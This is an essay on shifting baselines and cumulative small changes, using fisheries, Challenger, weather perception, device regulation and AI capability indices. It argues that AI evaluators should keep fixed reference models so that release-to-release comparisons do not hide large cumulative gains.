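The reference point can also shift when one generation replaces another, as the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described in his 1995 paper *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. Pauly noticed that fisheries scientists judged a stock of fish against its size at the start of their careers. Their successors started with a smaller stock and took that as normal. This can happen without anyone forgetting anything. If a stock shrinks by 30% during each of four careers, every scientist correctly reports a loss of 30%, but the total loss is 76%.

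Organisations can also come to accept exceptions to their own rules because the exceptions did no visible harm. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for this damage, but the shuttles returned safely, and NASA and its contractor came to treat it as an acceptable risk. They had records of the damage, but they took each safe return as further evidence that the seals were good enough.

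Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth flight, and the 24 safe flights before it were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. Even if every flight had carried a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, the first 24 would all have returned safely nearly three times in ten. An AI developer could also read too much into good outcomes. Suppose its policy requires it to finish all safety tests before a release, and it once releases a model with a test unfinished. Nothing bad happens, so the next exception looks like established practice.

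Modern biologists dispute the story, often told by writers on gradual change, that a frog will stay in slowly heated water until it boils to death. Some experimenters in the 1870s did report that frogs failed to react to very slow heating, but Victor Hutchison, a zoologist at the University of Oklahoma, called the story "entirely incorrect" because a frog in warming water becomes more and more active and gets out if it can. In 2018, researchers in São Paulo warmed bullfrogs in a dry container, though not as slowly as in the slowest of the old experiments. All 15 normally hydrated frogs left, at an average body temperature of about 36 °C, whether the heating was fast or slow. Unlike the frog in the story, they had a fixed limit that did not depend on how warm it had been a minute earlier.

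### Evidence on generations

Pauly's idea has been tested the most. In one set of interviews, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs, and few of the young fishers knew that large fish had ever been common. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies that compared what people of different ages regarded as normal in nature, or how much change they had noticed. Of the 77 measures in these studies, 64 had a clear direction, and older people had the higher baseline in 55 of those (86%). The figure was 22 out of 23 for fish and other natural resources, and 24 out of 31 for climate.

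The review counts only the direction of each result, so a tiny difference in a small sample weighs as much as a big one in a large sample. The studies scored on average only two out of five for quality. All of them questioned people of different ages at a single time rather than following the same people over the years. Old and young people may differ for reasons other than a shift in what the population regards as normal, and some old people may remember the environment as richer than it was. Soga and Gaston think false memories are unlikely to explain much, because nearly all the studies took place where the environment was getting worse.

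*Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) reports a British survey that used online questionnaires to ask the public about long-term changes in ten bird species. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), the reference point appeared to shift with each generation, but only a few participants showed "personal amnesia", knowing how common the birds were now but remembering no change. For the house sparrow and the tree pipit, older participants were more likely both to know about the birds' decline and to support protecting them.

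Professionals may be less prone to the problem. Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021), in *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?*, found that managers' experience had no significant effect on their views of how abundant species were, had been at their peak, or should be. A larger sample might have revealed an effect, but one too small to matter much in practice. Perhaps these managers rely on bird counts more than on memory. If so, that is encouraging for AI evaluators, who also have records.

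Nearly all of this research concerns things that were getting scarcer or worse, and newcomers expected less. There is little evidence on cases like AI, where models are becoming more capable and newcomers should expect more. Soga and Gaston found younger people with the higher baseline in only nine measures, but hardly any of the studies came from places where nature was recovering, so this is weak evidence of how people respond to improvement.

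### How long unusual weather stays worth mentioning

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, found a way to measure how fast a baseline moves within people's lifetimes. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many in each county and week were about the weather. They then compared each county's weekly temperatures with local averages for 1981 to 1990. Because warming since then varied by county and by week of the year, they could test whether people reacted differently to the same unusual temperature when they had recently experienced it often.

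Moore and colleagues found that a cold spell drew extra comment where it was unusual for the place and season, but no longer did after more than five years of such cold. Unusual heat stopped drawing extra comment even sooner, although that estimate is less precise. The pattern fits a baseline made up of the weather from two to eight years ago, with the more recent of those years counting most. They applied this moving baseline to projections for a century of high emissions. The United States becomes much hotter relative to the fixed average for 1981 to 2010, but the typical year is only slightly warmer than the moving baseline, and 26% of years are cooler than it.

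People might stop remarking on the weather because they have adapted to it, say by buying warmer coats. To check, the researchers measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Unusual cold and humid heat made these posts gloomier even after five to ten years of exposure, so people had stopped being surprised by the weather but still suffered from it as much as before. Twitter users are not representative of the public, and a person may stop posting about warm winters while still believing that the climate is changing. But comparing comments with mood is a good approach because both come from the same places and weeks.

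The same distinction applies to AI. If companies have learnt to repair security flaws faster, a model that is good at finding flaws may do less harm today than an equally able model would have done two years ago, so it is reasonable to worry less about it. But if people have only grown used to such models, they should worry as much as they did before.

The figure of two to eight years does not apply to AI, however. Someone whose idea of a normal AI model was two years old would see a time horizon about 40 times longer than she expected, and could hardly miss the difference. AI progress can pass unnoticed only if people's baseline moves within months. That could happen, since people who use an AI model every day get its successor in the same product under nearly the same name. Generations of workers can also be short in this field. A tester hired in 2026 may never have used the original GPT-4,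 and she can no longer try it.

### Curves and yes-or-no records

How a gradual change is graphed also affects how people see it. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters and skating on the lake. Half saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph that showed only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs, using different data with equally strong trends over time.

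People who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10, while people who saw the temperatures rated it at 6.6. This is a moderate difference, about four tenths of the spread between individuals. It remained when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures, so people had not simply failed to spot the trend, and it appeared again with real lake and temperature records. The paper, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2025.

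A second experiment, with 398 people, helps explain the result. Among those who saw a lake record, 73% said the data contained a sudden change, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The researchers had built a constant rate of change into both kinds of graph, so neither contained a sudden one. People who thought they saw a break also rated the impact higher. Liu and colleagues then showed that an ideal statistical reasoner looking for a single break makes the same mistake. Temperatures vary from year to year, so a slow rise can pass for ordinary variation around an average. The lake data show only whether the lake froze each winter, and a run of frozen winters followed by a run of mostly unfrozen ones looks more like a sudden change in the odds of freezing.

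"No model could do this task in 2024, and now one can" is easier to understand than a rising curve, and it can be just as accurate. But it also makes people more likely to see a break in steady growth, and so to identify a departure from the status quo that the data don't show. A report that lists newly solved tasks is less likely to mislead if it also shows the curve.

### When a category widens

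Gradual change does not always make people complacent. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments. In six of them, people's standards became more inclusive over time. In the simplest, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

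As clear cases became rare, people also began to count doubtful faces as threatening and doubtful research proposals as unethical. Warning people that blue dots would become rarer did not stop the drift, and neither did telling them to be consistent. Offering a $10 bonus to the most consistent participants reduced the drift but did not remove it.

Safety reviewers' standards could drift in the same way. If seriously worrying test results become rare, reviewers may start to flag mild ones and conclude that models are as dangerous as ever. But in the remaining experiment, Levari and colleagues instead raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, and people became stricter about what they called blue. If alarming results become more common as models improve, reviewers' baseline might therefore shift, so that it takes worse results to alarm them.

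The widening does not always happen. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that most research on rare targets, largely from tasks in which people search a picture for something, has found the opposite. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, because they become more reluctant to count a doubtful item as one. Without testing reviewers, nobody can say which way their standards would drift, but the experiments give little reason to expect those standards to stay fixed.

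### What people stop calling intelligence

The well-known "AI effect" looks like a shifting baseline in how people judge AI. Once a program can do something, people stop calling it intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed this up by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

Chess is the usual example of an intelligence test that people dropped after a machine passed it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter expected that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could do nothing else. People who then dropped the test may have moved the goalposts, but they may also have learnt that Hofstadter was wrong and that good chess needs less than he had thought. A critic who drops a test after a machine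 passes it should be able to say what the machine's way of passing revealed, because if the test's only fault is that a machine has passed it, the standard has moved.

The Turing test is harder to judge. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as thinking if people could not tell its written conversation from a person's. In the spring of 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, reported an experiment in which judges chatted with a person and a program side by side for five minutes, then said which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular human character. The reaction was muted, even though the test had stood for machine intelligence for 75 years.

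The muted reaction fits two explanations equally well: a shifting baseline and a low opinion of the Turing test. By then, huge numbers of people had been chatting with AI programs for more than two years. But many AI researchers had also long thought that the test mostly measures how easily people are fooled, and in the same experiment judges took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time.

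Nobody appears to have directly measured a shifting baseline in judgements of AI, as Moore and colleagues did for the weather. Anecdotes, such as Mowshowitz's late mention of a new flagship model in his newsletter, fit the idea but could have other explanations, such as a busy week. Researchers could test it cheaply by showing the same people the same answers from a 2023 model every six months and asking how capable the model seems. Because the answers don't change, a steady fall in the ratings would show how fast the standard is rising.

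### Working with a dated reference model

Evaluators can guard against the problem without waiting for that test by choosing a reference model, recording its exact version and date, and measuring later models against it. They should choose it before the next results arrive, because the choice greatly affects the numbers. Mythos Preview's time horizon is 270 times that of GPT-4 but only four and a half times that of GPT-5, from August 2025. Both figures are correct, so an advocate could pick whichever suits the argument. Climate scientists also have no single natural baseline and, as Moore and colleagues note, use periods ranging from preindustrial times to the last thirty years.

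The purpose of the comparison can narrow the choice of reference. If the question is whether today's models still fall under a release practice that people came to accept in 2023, the reference should be a model from 2023. An evaluator who later has good reason to adopt a newer reference can publish results against both for a while, so readers can see how much of the apparent change comes from the switch.

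A reference model is useful only while evaluators can still compare other models with it. They should keep the old tasks, settings and complete answers as well as the scores, since they may need them to correct the scoring later. METR could place GPT-4 on its enlarged set of tasks in January 2026 only because it had run the model before OpenAI withdrew it. A developer can keep a working copy of its reference model for testing after customers lose access.

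Each release report can give two figures, for example that the new model's time horizon is 37% longer than its predecessor's and 270 times longer than the fixed reference model's. Customers need the first figure to decide whether to upgrade. A rule that compares each model only with its predecessor leaves out the second, which is needed to decide whether AI development has departed from the status quo.

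Human judgements need a fixed reference too, and the experiments with dots suggest that telling reviewers to be consistent is not enough. A review team can mix a few unlabelled old cases into every new batch. If reviewers pass an answer that the team flagged two years ago, either the team has learnt something or its standard has drifted, and it should find out which before it trusts the new verdicts.

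Exceptions need a remedy other than record-keeping, because NASA had records of the damaged seals and flew anyway. A developer that makes an exception to its safety rules can give it an end date and require anyone who wants to renew it to justify it against the original rule. "We did this last time and nothing happened" then counts only as the limited evidence that a handful of safe releases provides. If the developer comes to think the rule was too strict, it can change the rule openly and give its reasons.

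## Measuring how far each release moves

A fixed reference model shows how far AI has come in total. The argument that no single step matters depends on each step being small, but people who make it seldom check this. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows a rough check because it puts more than three years of models on one scale.

### Twenty-two steps, two of them large

Epoch AI's table gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 in March 2023. After that, 22 models each set a new record, ending with GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3 in April 2026. The median gain over the previous record was about one point, and the total gain was 35.5 points.

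Two steps were far larger. OpenAI's o1-preview raised the record by 5.9 points in September 2024, and its o1 added 6.2 in December, which together make up 34% of the total gain. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so each of these steps equalled roughly a year of progress at the older pace. The premise that every step is small is therefore false for this series. Someone could still argue that six points are too few to matter, but that claim needs its own defence.

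The median is less robust than the share of the two largest steps because it depends on what counts as a step. Developers often release several versions of a model on the same day, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, and counting each version separately gives more and smaller steps. A later edition of the index, which adds Claude Fable 5 as a record-holder in June 2026, gives a third set of figures.

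| What counts as a step | Steps | Median (points) | Share of the two largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every record-setting model | 22 | 1.0 | 34% |
| The best model of each release day | 16 | 1.7 | 36% |
| The same, in the later edition | 17 | 2.0 | 35% |

The typical step is also smaller than the uncertainty about any one score. In the first table, the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.4 to 170.3. In the later edition, it still spans about six points, from 159.0 to 164.9. The scores of two models that took many of the same tests may share some errors, so the difference between them can be more certain than either score. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new record but acknowledges that some increases fall within the intervals.

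The steps are so small that the record-setting model differs between the two editions. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 sets the record in February 2026, and Fable 5 misses it in June by 0.3 points. In the later edition, Opus 4.6 misses the record by 0.1 points and Fable 5 beats it by 0.8. Epoch AI recalculates the index as it adds models and benchmarks, and small changes in the scores reversed both results. If a rule had required a special review of every record-setting model, the model selected would have depended on when someone looked up the scores.

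Customers who use only one company's models see different steps from those in the industry's record. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5.9 points more than Opus 4.5, released ten weeks earlier. That step is as large as the one to o1-preview, but it beat the industry's previous record by only 0.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored very slightly below GPT-5.

### The scale decides how the steps look

A one-point step means little to anyone who doesn't work with the index. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. If C is a model's score and h₀ the horizon of a model that scores C₀, the rule says that

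h = h₀ × 2^((C − C₀)/5)

One point then lengthens the horizon by about 15%, and six points lengthen it 2.3-fold.

The formula also explains why the same models can rise in equal steps on the ECI and ever more steeply on a chart in hours. A five-point step on the ECI takes a model from 4 minutes to 8 at the low end and from two hours to four further up, an increase thirty times as large in minutes.

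Percentage scores on a single benchmark rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%, even if the models improve steadily. If, for example, a gain of five index points multiplies a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, a two-point gain lifts a model from 45% to 55% when its ability roughly matches the test's difficulty. A model ten points below that level rises only from about 10% to 14% with the same gain.

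The best scale depends on the question. An employer who wants to know how much work a model could take over has good reason to measure in hours. Ratios or the ECI are better for comparing the pace of progress in two periods, because any steady doubling looks like an acceleration when measured in hours. A claim that a release was a leap should state the scale used, since people can choose a scale to fit a conclusion they have already reached.

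### Has progress sped up?

AI development can depart from the status quo through a large single step, or through a lasting change of pace, which can happen without any large step. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a lasting change of pace on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

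The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Any flexible curve can be made to fit past data, so they judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. They fitted each curve to the data up to some date, compared its predictions with the models released in the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

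On three of the four measures, the single straight line predicted less accurately than accelerating curves. The best predictor overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with a jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. This is consistent with the large steps to o1-preview and o1. In its later analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024.

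WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training models for. But there was only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

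Several of the accelerating curves predicted almost equally well, which is the most important limitation for anyone looking for the point at which AI development departed from the status quo. A pair of straight lines would mean that the pace changed once, in late 2024, and has been steady since, while a smooth curve that keeps getting steeper would mean that the pace is still rising and there was no such moment. Data up to the spring of 2026 were not enough to determine which is right.

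### Benchmarks and real work

METR's update of 20 November 2026 found that some AI abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models failed to design a useful evaluation. In a second test of judgement, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and said the shortfall did not surprise him.

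Two judgement tasks are weak evidence for a general conclusion, but we would expect this result if training works best where a computer can mark the answers. The result also means that a release's gain on a coding scale may be a poor guide to its gain in, say, choosing a research project.

Naam supports this objection with figures from inside the companies. He estimates that, on real research work, AI completes tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI 80% of the time, after adjusting in the models' favour for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. The horizons people infer from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing generally skilled programmers, while an expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark figures would be three to four times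 too high.

A constant gap would not affect the size of the steps, since a doubling is the same size of step from any starting point. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened far more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts implied.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives a more encouraging picture of the same kind of work. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could handle at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. Both accounts can be right if models are quickly gaining a fair chance of completing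 long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. Success also varied with the kind of work, as agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

### How gradual gains produce abrupt effects

Reliability matters so much because long tasks consist of many steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and no mistake can be repaired, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. For a task of 100 steps:

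| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

These three models would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but on the whole task one usually fails and another nearly always succeeds. The last column shows that halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can complete half the time. If the error rate halved at regular intervals, that alone would make the time horizon grow exponentially.

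Real models don't follow this formula exactly. It implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, that would put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. Models can also correct some of their mistakes, and they fail at some tasks for reasons unrelated to length. Even so, a small gain in reliability can have a large effect on long tasks.

The effect becomes more abrupt when people decide whether to use the result. A programmer might need an hour to do a job herself and half an hour to explain it to an AI model and check the answer. If the model fails, she still has to do the job. At a success rate of 45%, using the model takes her 63 minutes on average, so she is better off without it. At 55%, it takes her 57 minutes, so she goes from handing over no jobs of that kind to handing over all of them. Someone whose checks take longer will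 switch later, so society as a whole may change more gradually than any one user.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Scores on some tasks, including arithmetic, stayed close to zero as models grew, then rose sharply. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from the scoring. For example, a five-digit answer counts as correct only if all five digits are correct. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time gets 3% of the answers right. At 80% per digit it gets 33%, and at 95% it gets 77%. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

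Partial credit did not remove every jump. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tests, models did no better than guessing until their error in training fell below a certain value, even when the scoring was smooth. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that researchers could partly predict when larger models would begin to succeed at a task by giving smaller ones extra training on it. By then, researchers were more interested in predicting jumps than in arguing over whether they were real, and prediction is also more useful to rule-makers. A smooth score can give early warning of a sudden success, but the success is still just as important.

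### Claude Mythos Preview: a jump or the trend?

Claude Mythos Preview is the strongest candidate among 2026 releases for a break from the status quo. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but withheld it from general release because it could find and exploit security flaws.

The case for a jump rests on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes internal tests and so cannot be compared directly with Epoch AI's scores. Anthropic's earlier models lay close to a straight line, and Mythos Preview was well above it. The size of the jump depends heavily on where the line is taken to bend. If it bends at Opus 4.5, the pace rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.9 times. If it bends at Opus 4.6, the pace rises from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.3 times. Opus 4.6 had come out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the steeper slope depends almost entirely on that one model, and it would have been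 far gentler if the same gain had taken four months. Anthropic said that it did not know whether the faster pace would last, and Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old line.

Compared with the rest of the industry, Mythos Preview may have been only slightly ahead of trend. Epoch AI has no score for it, but the later edition of the index gives 162.5 points to Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, describes Fable 5 as "a defanged Mythos", because it solves most problems but refuses security work. A straight line through the record-setting reasoning models in that edition reaches about 159.5 on the day Mythos Preview was announced in April and 162 on the day Fable 5 came out. If Mythos Preview was as capable as Fable 5, it was about three points above the line in April, or two and a half months early, and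 the same ability was almost exactly on trend by June.

On the same assumption, the step looks nearly twice as large when measured against Anthropic's own earlier model as against the best public model. Fable 5 scored 7.5 points more than Opus 4.6, but only 3.9 more than the best public model on the day of the April announcement. Even the 3.9-point step is larger than any other since o1. Naam similarly says that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors.

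Time horizons don't settle how far each release moves. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, against 12 for Opus 4.6, but its interval for the older model is so wide that the true increase could be anything from large to zero. Lee had already made the same point about Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was twice that of the previous leader from two months earlier. Nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

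The evidence on general capability suggests that the model arrived somewhat ahead of the trend rather than breaking it. There may still have been a jump in its ability to carry out cyberattacks, which is the ability that worried Anthropic. The ECI combines dozens of benchmarks, so a model could become far better at exploiting security flaws while its overall score barely changed. Reviewers concerned about one dangerous ability need a scale that measures that ability.

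### Release dates and unreleased models

Mythos Preview also shows how much the apparent size of a step depends on the date assigned to it. METR tested an early version in March, Anthropic announced the model in April, and the public could use Fable 5 from 9 June. Willison recounts that three days later the US government put it under export controls, which kept it from users until 1 July. Because the trend rises 14 points a year, the same ability would have looked nearly four points ahead of it in mid-March and slightly behind it in July.

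If two companies' models both improve by 14 points a year, the company that releases a model every month will show steps of about 1.2 points, and the one that releases a model every six months will show steps of 7. Frequent releases can also make progress look faster in a statistical analysis, because busy periods contribute more data points. To check for this, Epoch AI repeated its tests with a value for every day, estimated by drawing straight lines between records, and reached the same broad conclusions.

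GPT-5 followed a series of closely spaced releases, so people who expected another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 compared it with o3 and saw a modest improvement. It scored only about 2.5 points more than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, but 24 points more than GPT-4. Epoch AI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, and GPT-4 with GPT-3, on the tests that mattered at the time and found dramatic gains in both cases. But a long wait does not guarantee a large step. GPT-4 held the record for 352 days before Claude 3 Opus beat it by less than a point.

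Outsiders usually learn of a model's ability when a company announces it, though the company's staff may have been using the model for months. If the company holds back two models and releases the third, the public sees one large step where the staff saw three smaller ones. In November 2026, Mowshowitz noted that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speedup in its progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. That change is small compared with METR's range of 1.3 to 3. The internal models matter more for the shape of the curve, because they fill in the gaps between public releases. An evaluator can measure the steps more accurately by asking the developer when each model, released or not, first reached its score.

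### Turning points that people recognise afterwards

Users notice steps that don't show up in the index. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, counts three turning points in the year to November 2026. He dates the first to November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released its GPT-5.1 models. Until then, he had to correct AI coding tools so often that they didn't clearly save him time, but the results from Opus 4.5 were generally right.

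None of this shows in the ECI record. Opus 4.5 scored 149.6, nearly four points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier, and GPT-5.1 did no better than GPT-5. Willison's account fits the programmer who changes her habits when a model's success rate passes her break-even point. Reliability on his everyday coding jobs is what mattered, and an average over dozens of tests would not single that out.

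He recognised the change only "with hindsight". He recalls that programmers tried out the new tools over the December holidays and were ready to use them for real work by January. A later turning point for him was Fable 5, which could work its way to a goal by brute force if he gave it the right tools. Another was a leap in game design that he credits mainly to Claude Opus 5.5. In a talk he published on 27 September, five days after Opus 5.5 came out, he reassured people that designing a fun game still seemed to need a human. By 20 October, the model had spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing a dull strategy game of his and had made it, in his view, deeply entertaining.

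One programmer's list is weak evidence about AI in general, and an accountant or a biologist would surely choose other dates. In hindsight, it is also easy to credit a change to the release just before it, when better tools and two free weeks in December may have helped as much. But Willison follows new models about as closely as anyone, and after three weeks of heavy use he still could not decide whether Claude Fable 5.2 was a fourth turning point or "just another incremental improvement".

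A reviewer who has to decide before a release has even less evidence, because she lacks hindsight. She can still write down in advance what would count as a turning point, such as an 80% success rate on a particular job, and test the new model for it before it comes out.

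## Comparing each model with the one before it

Testing a frontier model thoroughly takes weeks, and many new versions differ little from the last, so several rules let a developer skip the full tests when a new model is similar to an earlier one. This is sensible if reviewers have tested the earlier model in full. But if they passed that model too because it resembled its own predecessor, and so on back through the series, they can end up approving a dangerous model even though nobody ever ran the full tests.

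### What the comparison saves

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a full assessment required the company to map out how people might misuse the model, then test it without the safety training that could hide its abilities. Testers needed the tools and expert help that a realistic attacker would have, and they had to forecast how far later improvements might raise the results. Anthropic hoped to finish each assessment in about a month. If it had fully assessed a new model every two months, its testers would have spent half the year on this work.

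Anthropic originally planned to test every three months. It finished one round three days late, according to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because it had found that the shorter interval led teams to test more often but less well.

Testers would also find little new in many releases. A developer may fix a fault or offer a cheaper version of the same model, and would learn almost nothing from a month of testing by biologists and security experts. As with ECI scores, the difference between two models' results can also be more certain than either result.

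### How acceptable steps add up

Suppose reviewers pass any model that adds no more than a fraction r to the risk of its predecessor. After n releases, the risk can have grown by a factor of

(1 + r)ⁿ

although every model passed.

| Allowed increase per release | After 10 releases | After 20 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 10% | 2.6 times | 6.7 times |
| 20% | 6.2 times | 38 times |

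Twenty releases take a little over three years at one release every two months. Halving the allowed gain per release doesn't help if the developer also releases twice as often, since twenty steps of 5% allow as much growth as ten of 10%. A developer can also split an improvement that would break the 10% rule, for example by releasing a 21% gain as two successive gains of 10%.

The table shows the most risk that the rule permits. Actual risk may grow more slowly, or fall, if safeguards improve along with capabilities. But reviewers who compare each model only with the one before it have no figure for the total, so they can't tell which is happening.

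Reviewers can let dangerous capabilities grow even if they mean to allow no growth. Suppose they test each model on 100 dangerous tasks and hold it back only if it does better than its predecessor by a statistically significant margin, using the usual standard. For success rates near 50%, that margin is about 14 percentage points, so the test will miss a true gain of 5 points about nine times in ten. Six such gains raise the success rate from 35% to 65%, a change that directly comparing the first model with the last would almost certainly detect.

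Statisticians who design drug trials call this problem biocreep. A company can win approval for a new drug by showing that it is at most a set margin worse than an existing one. If each later company compares its drug only with the one approved just before it, the small losses can add up, and doctors may end up with a drug that is no better than a placebo. The usual advice is to compare each new drug with the best established treatment, even if another drug was approved more recently.

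### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

The best-documented precedent is American regulation of medical devices. A 1976 law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) broad powers over devices, but Congress did not want every new one to go through a full review. Under section 510(k), a maker can sell a device by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market. The new device must have the same intended use, and any new technology in it must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The earlier device may have reached the market in the same way, or may have been on sale before the law.

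DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, used this route for its ASR hip system, in which a metal ball turns in a metal socket. The rubbing surfaces released metal particles that damaged tissue in some patients. DePuy recalled the product in August 2010, after British records showed that about one patient in eight needed a repeat operation within five years.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the implant's clearance back to 95 earlier devices. A maker could claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices as well as to whole ones, so the FDA could clear a new combination of parts even if nobody had studied how they worked together. The paper also notes that the FDA had never assessed many of the devices used for such comparisons, and that some had gone out of use because patients did badly with them. *Researchers Push FDA To Raise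 Standards For Metal-On-Metal Hips*, a report on the study in the trade publication The Gray Sheet, adds that flaws in the process kept the FDA from noticing how often these hips needed repeat surgery.

The 510(k) case shows that a regulator can apply a test of similarity for decades without anyone adding up the changes. It can't show how often the 510(k) route fails, because the FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year that way and this product was chosen because it failed. The case also doesn't separate the harm done by many small differences from the harm done by never having tested the first devices properly.

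The FDA first responded on 6 May 2011 by ordering makers of metal-on-metal hips to study how patients fared after surgery, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). In 2016 it closed the 510(k) route to metal-on-metal total hip replacements. Makers now need premarket approval, which requires them to show that the device itself is safe and effective. Rita Redberg, senior author on the ancestry study, told UCSF (2013) that even premarket approval does not always involve randomised trials, and that these devices should have both the approval and the trials.

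In 2018 the FDA reported that nearly a fifth of 510(k) clearances relied on a device more than ten years old, and proposed to steer makers towards newer ones. That raises the standard if newer devices are safer, but it also makes the chain of comparisons longer. The following year the FDA opened an optional route for some well-understood devices, in which the maker tests its product against fixed performance criteria instead of an earlier product, so no chain can form.

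Reviewers of AI models have a big advantage over the FDA. A hip implant may take years to fail, but a developer that has kept its old models can run the same tests on its first and latest models within a week.

### When developers must test again

AI developers have compared each model with the one before it mainly to decide when a model is due for full testing. They have often measured the difference in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a better algorithm achieves the same performance with half the computation, using it counts as doubling the computation.

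Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through a full assessment. A model met this standard if its effective compute was at least four times that of the earlier model, or if six months' worth of later training and other improvements had built up. Otherwise the policy required no more testing, though the official in charge of it could still ask for some.

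The fourfold increase is measured from "the last one that had gone through a full assessment", which may be several models back. Suppose each model has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. No model would ever reach the fourfold mark if it were compared only with its immediate predecessor, but the fourth new model has about five times the effective compute of the last fully assessed one and so reaches it. Small steps therefore count towards the next full assessment. In that assessment, the testers judge the model against fixed capability thresholds, so it doesn't pass just because it has only five times the effective compute of an approved model.

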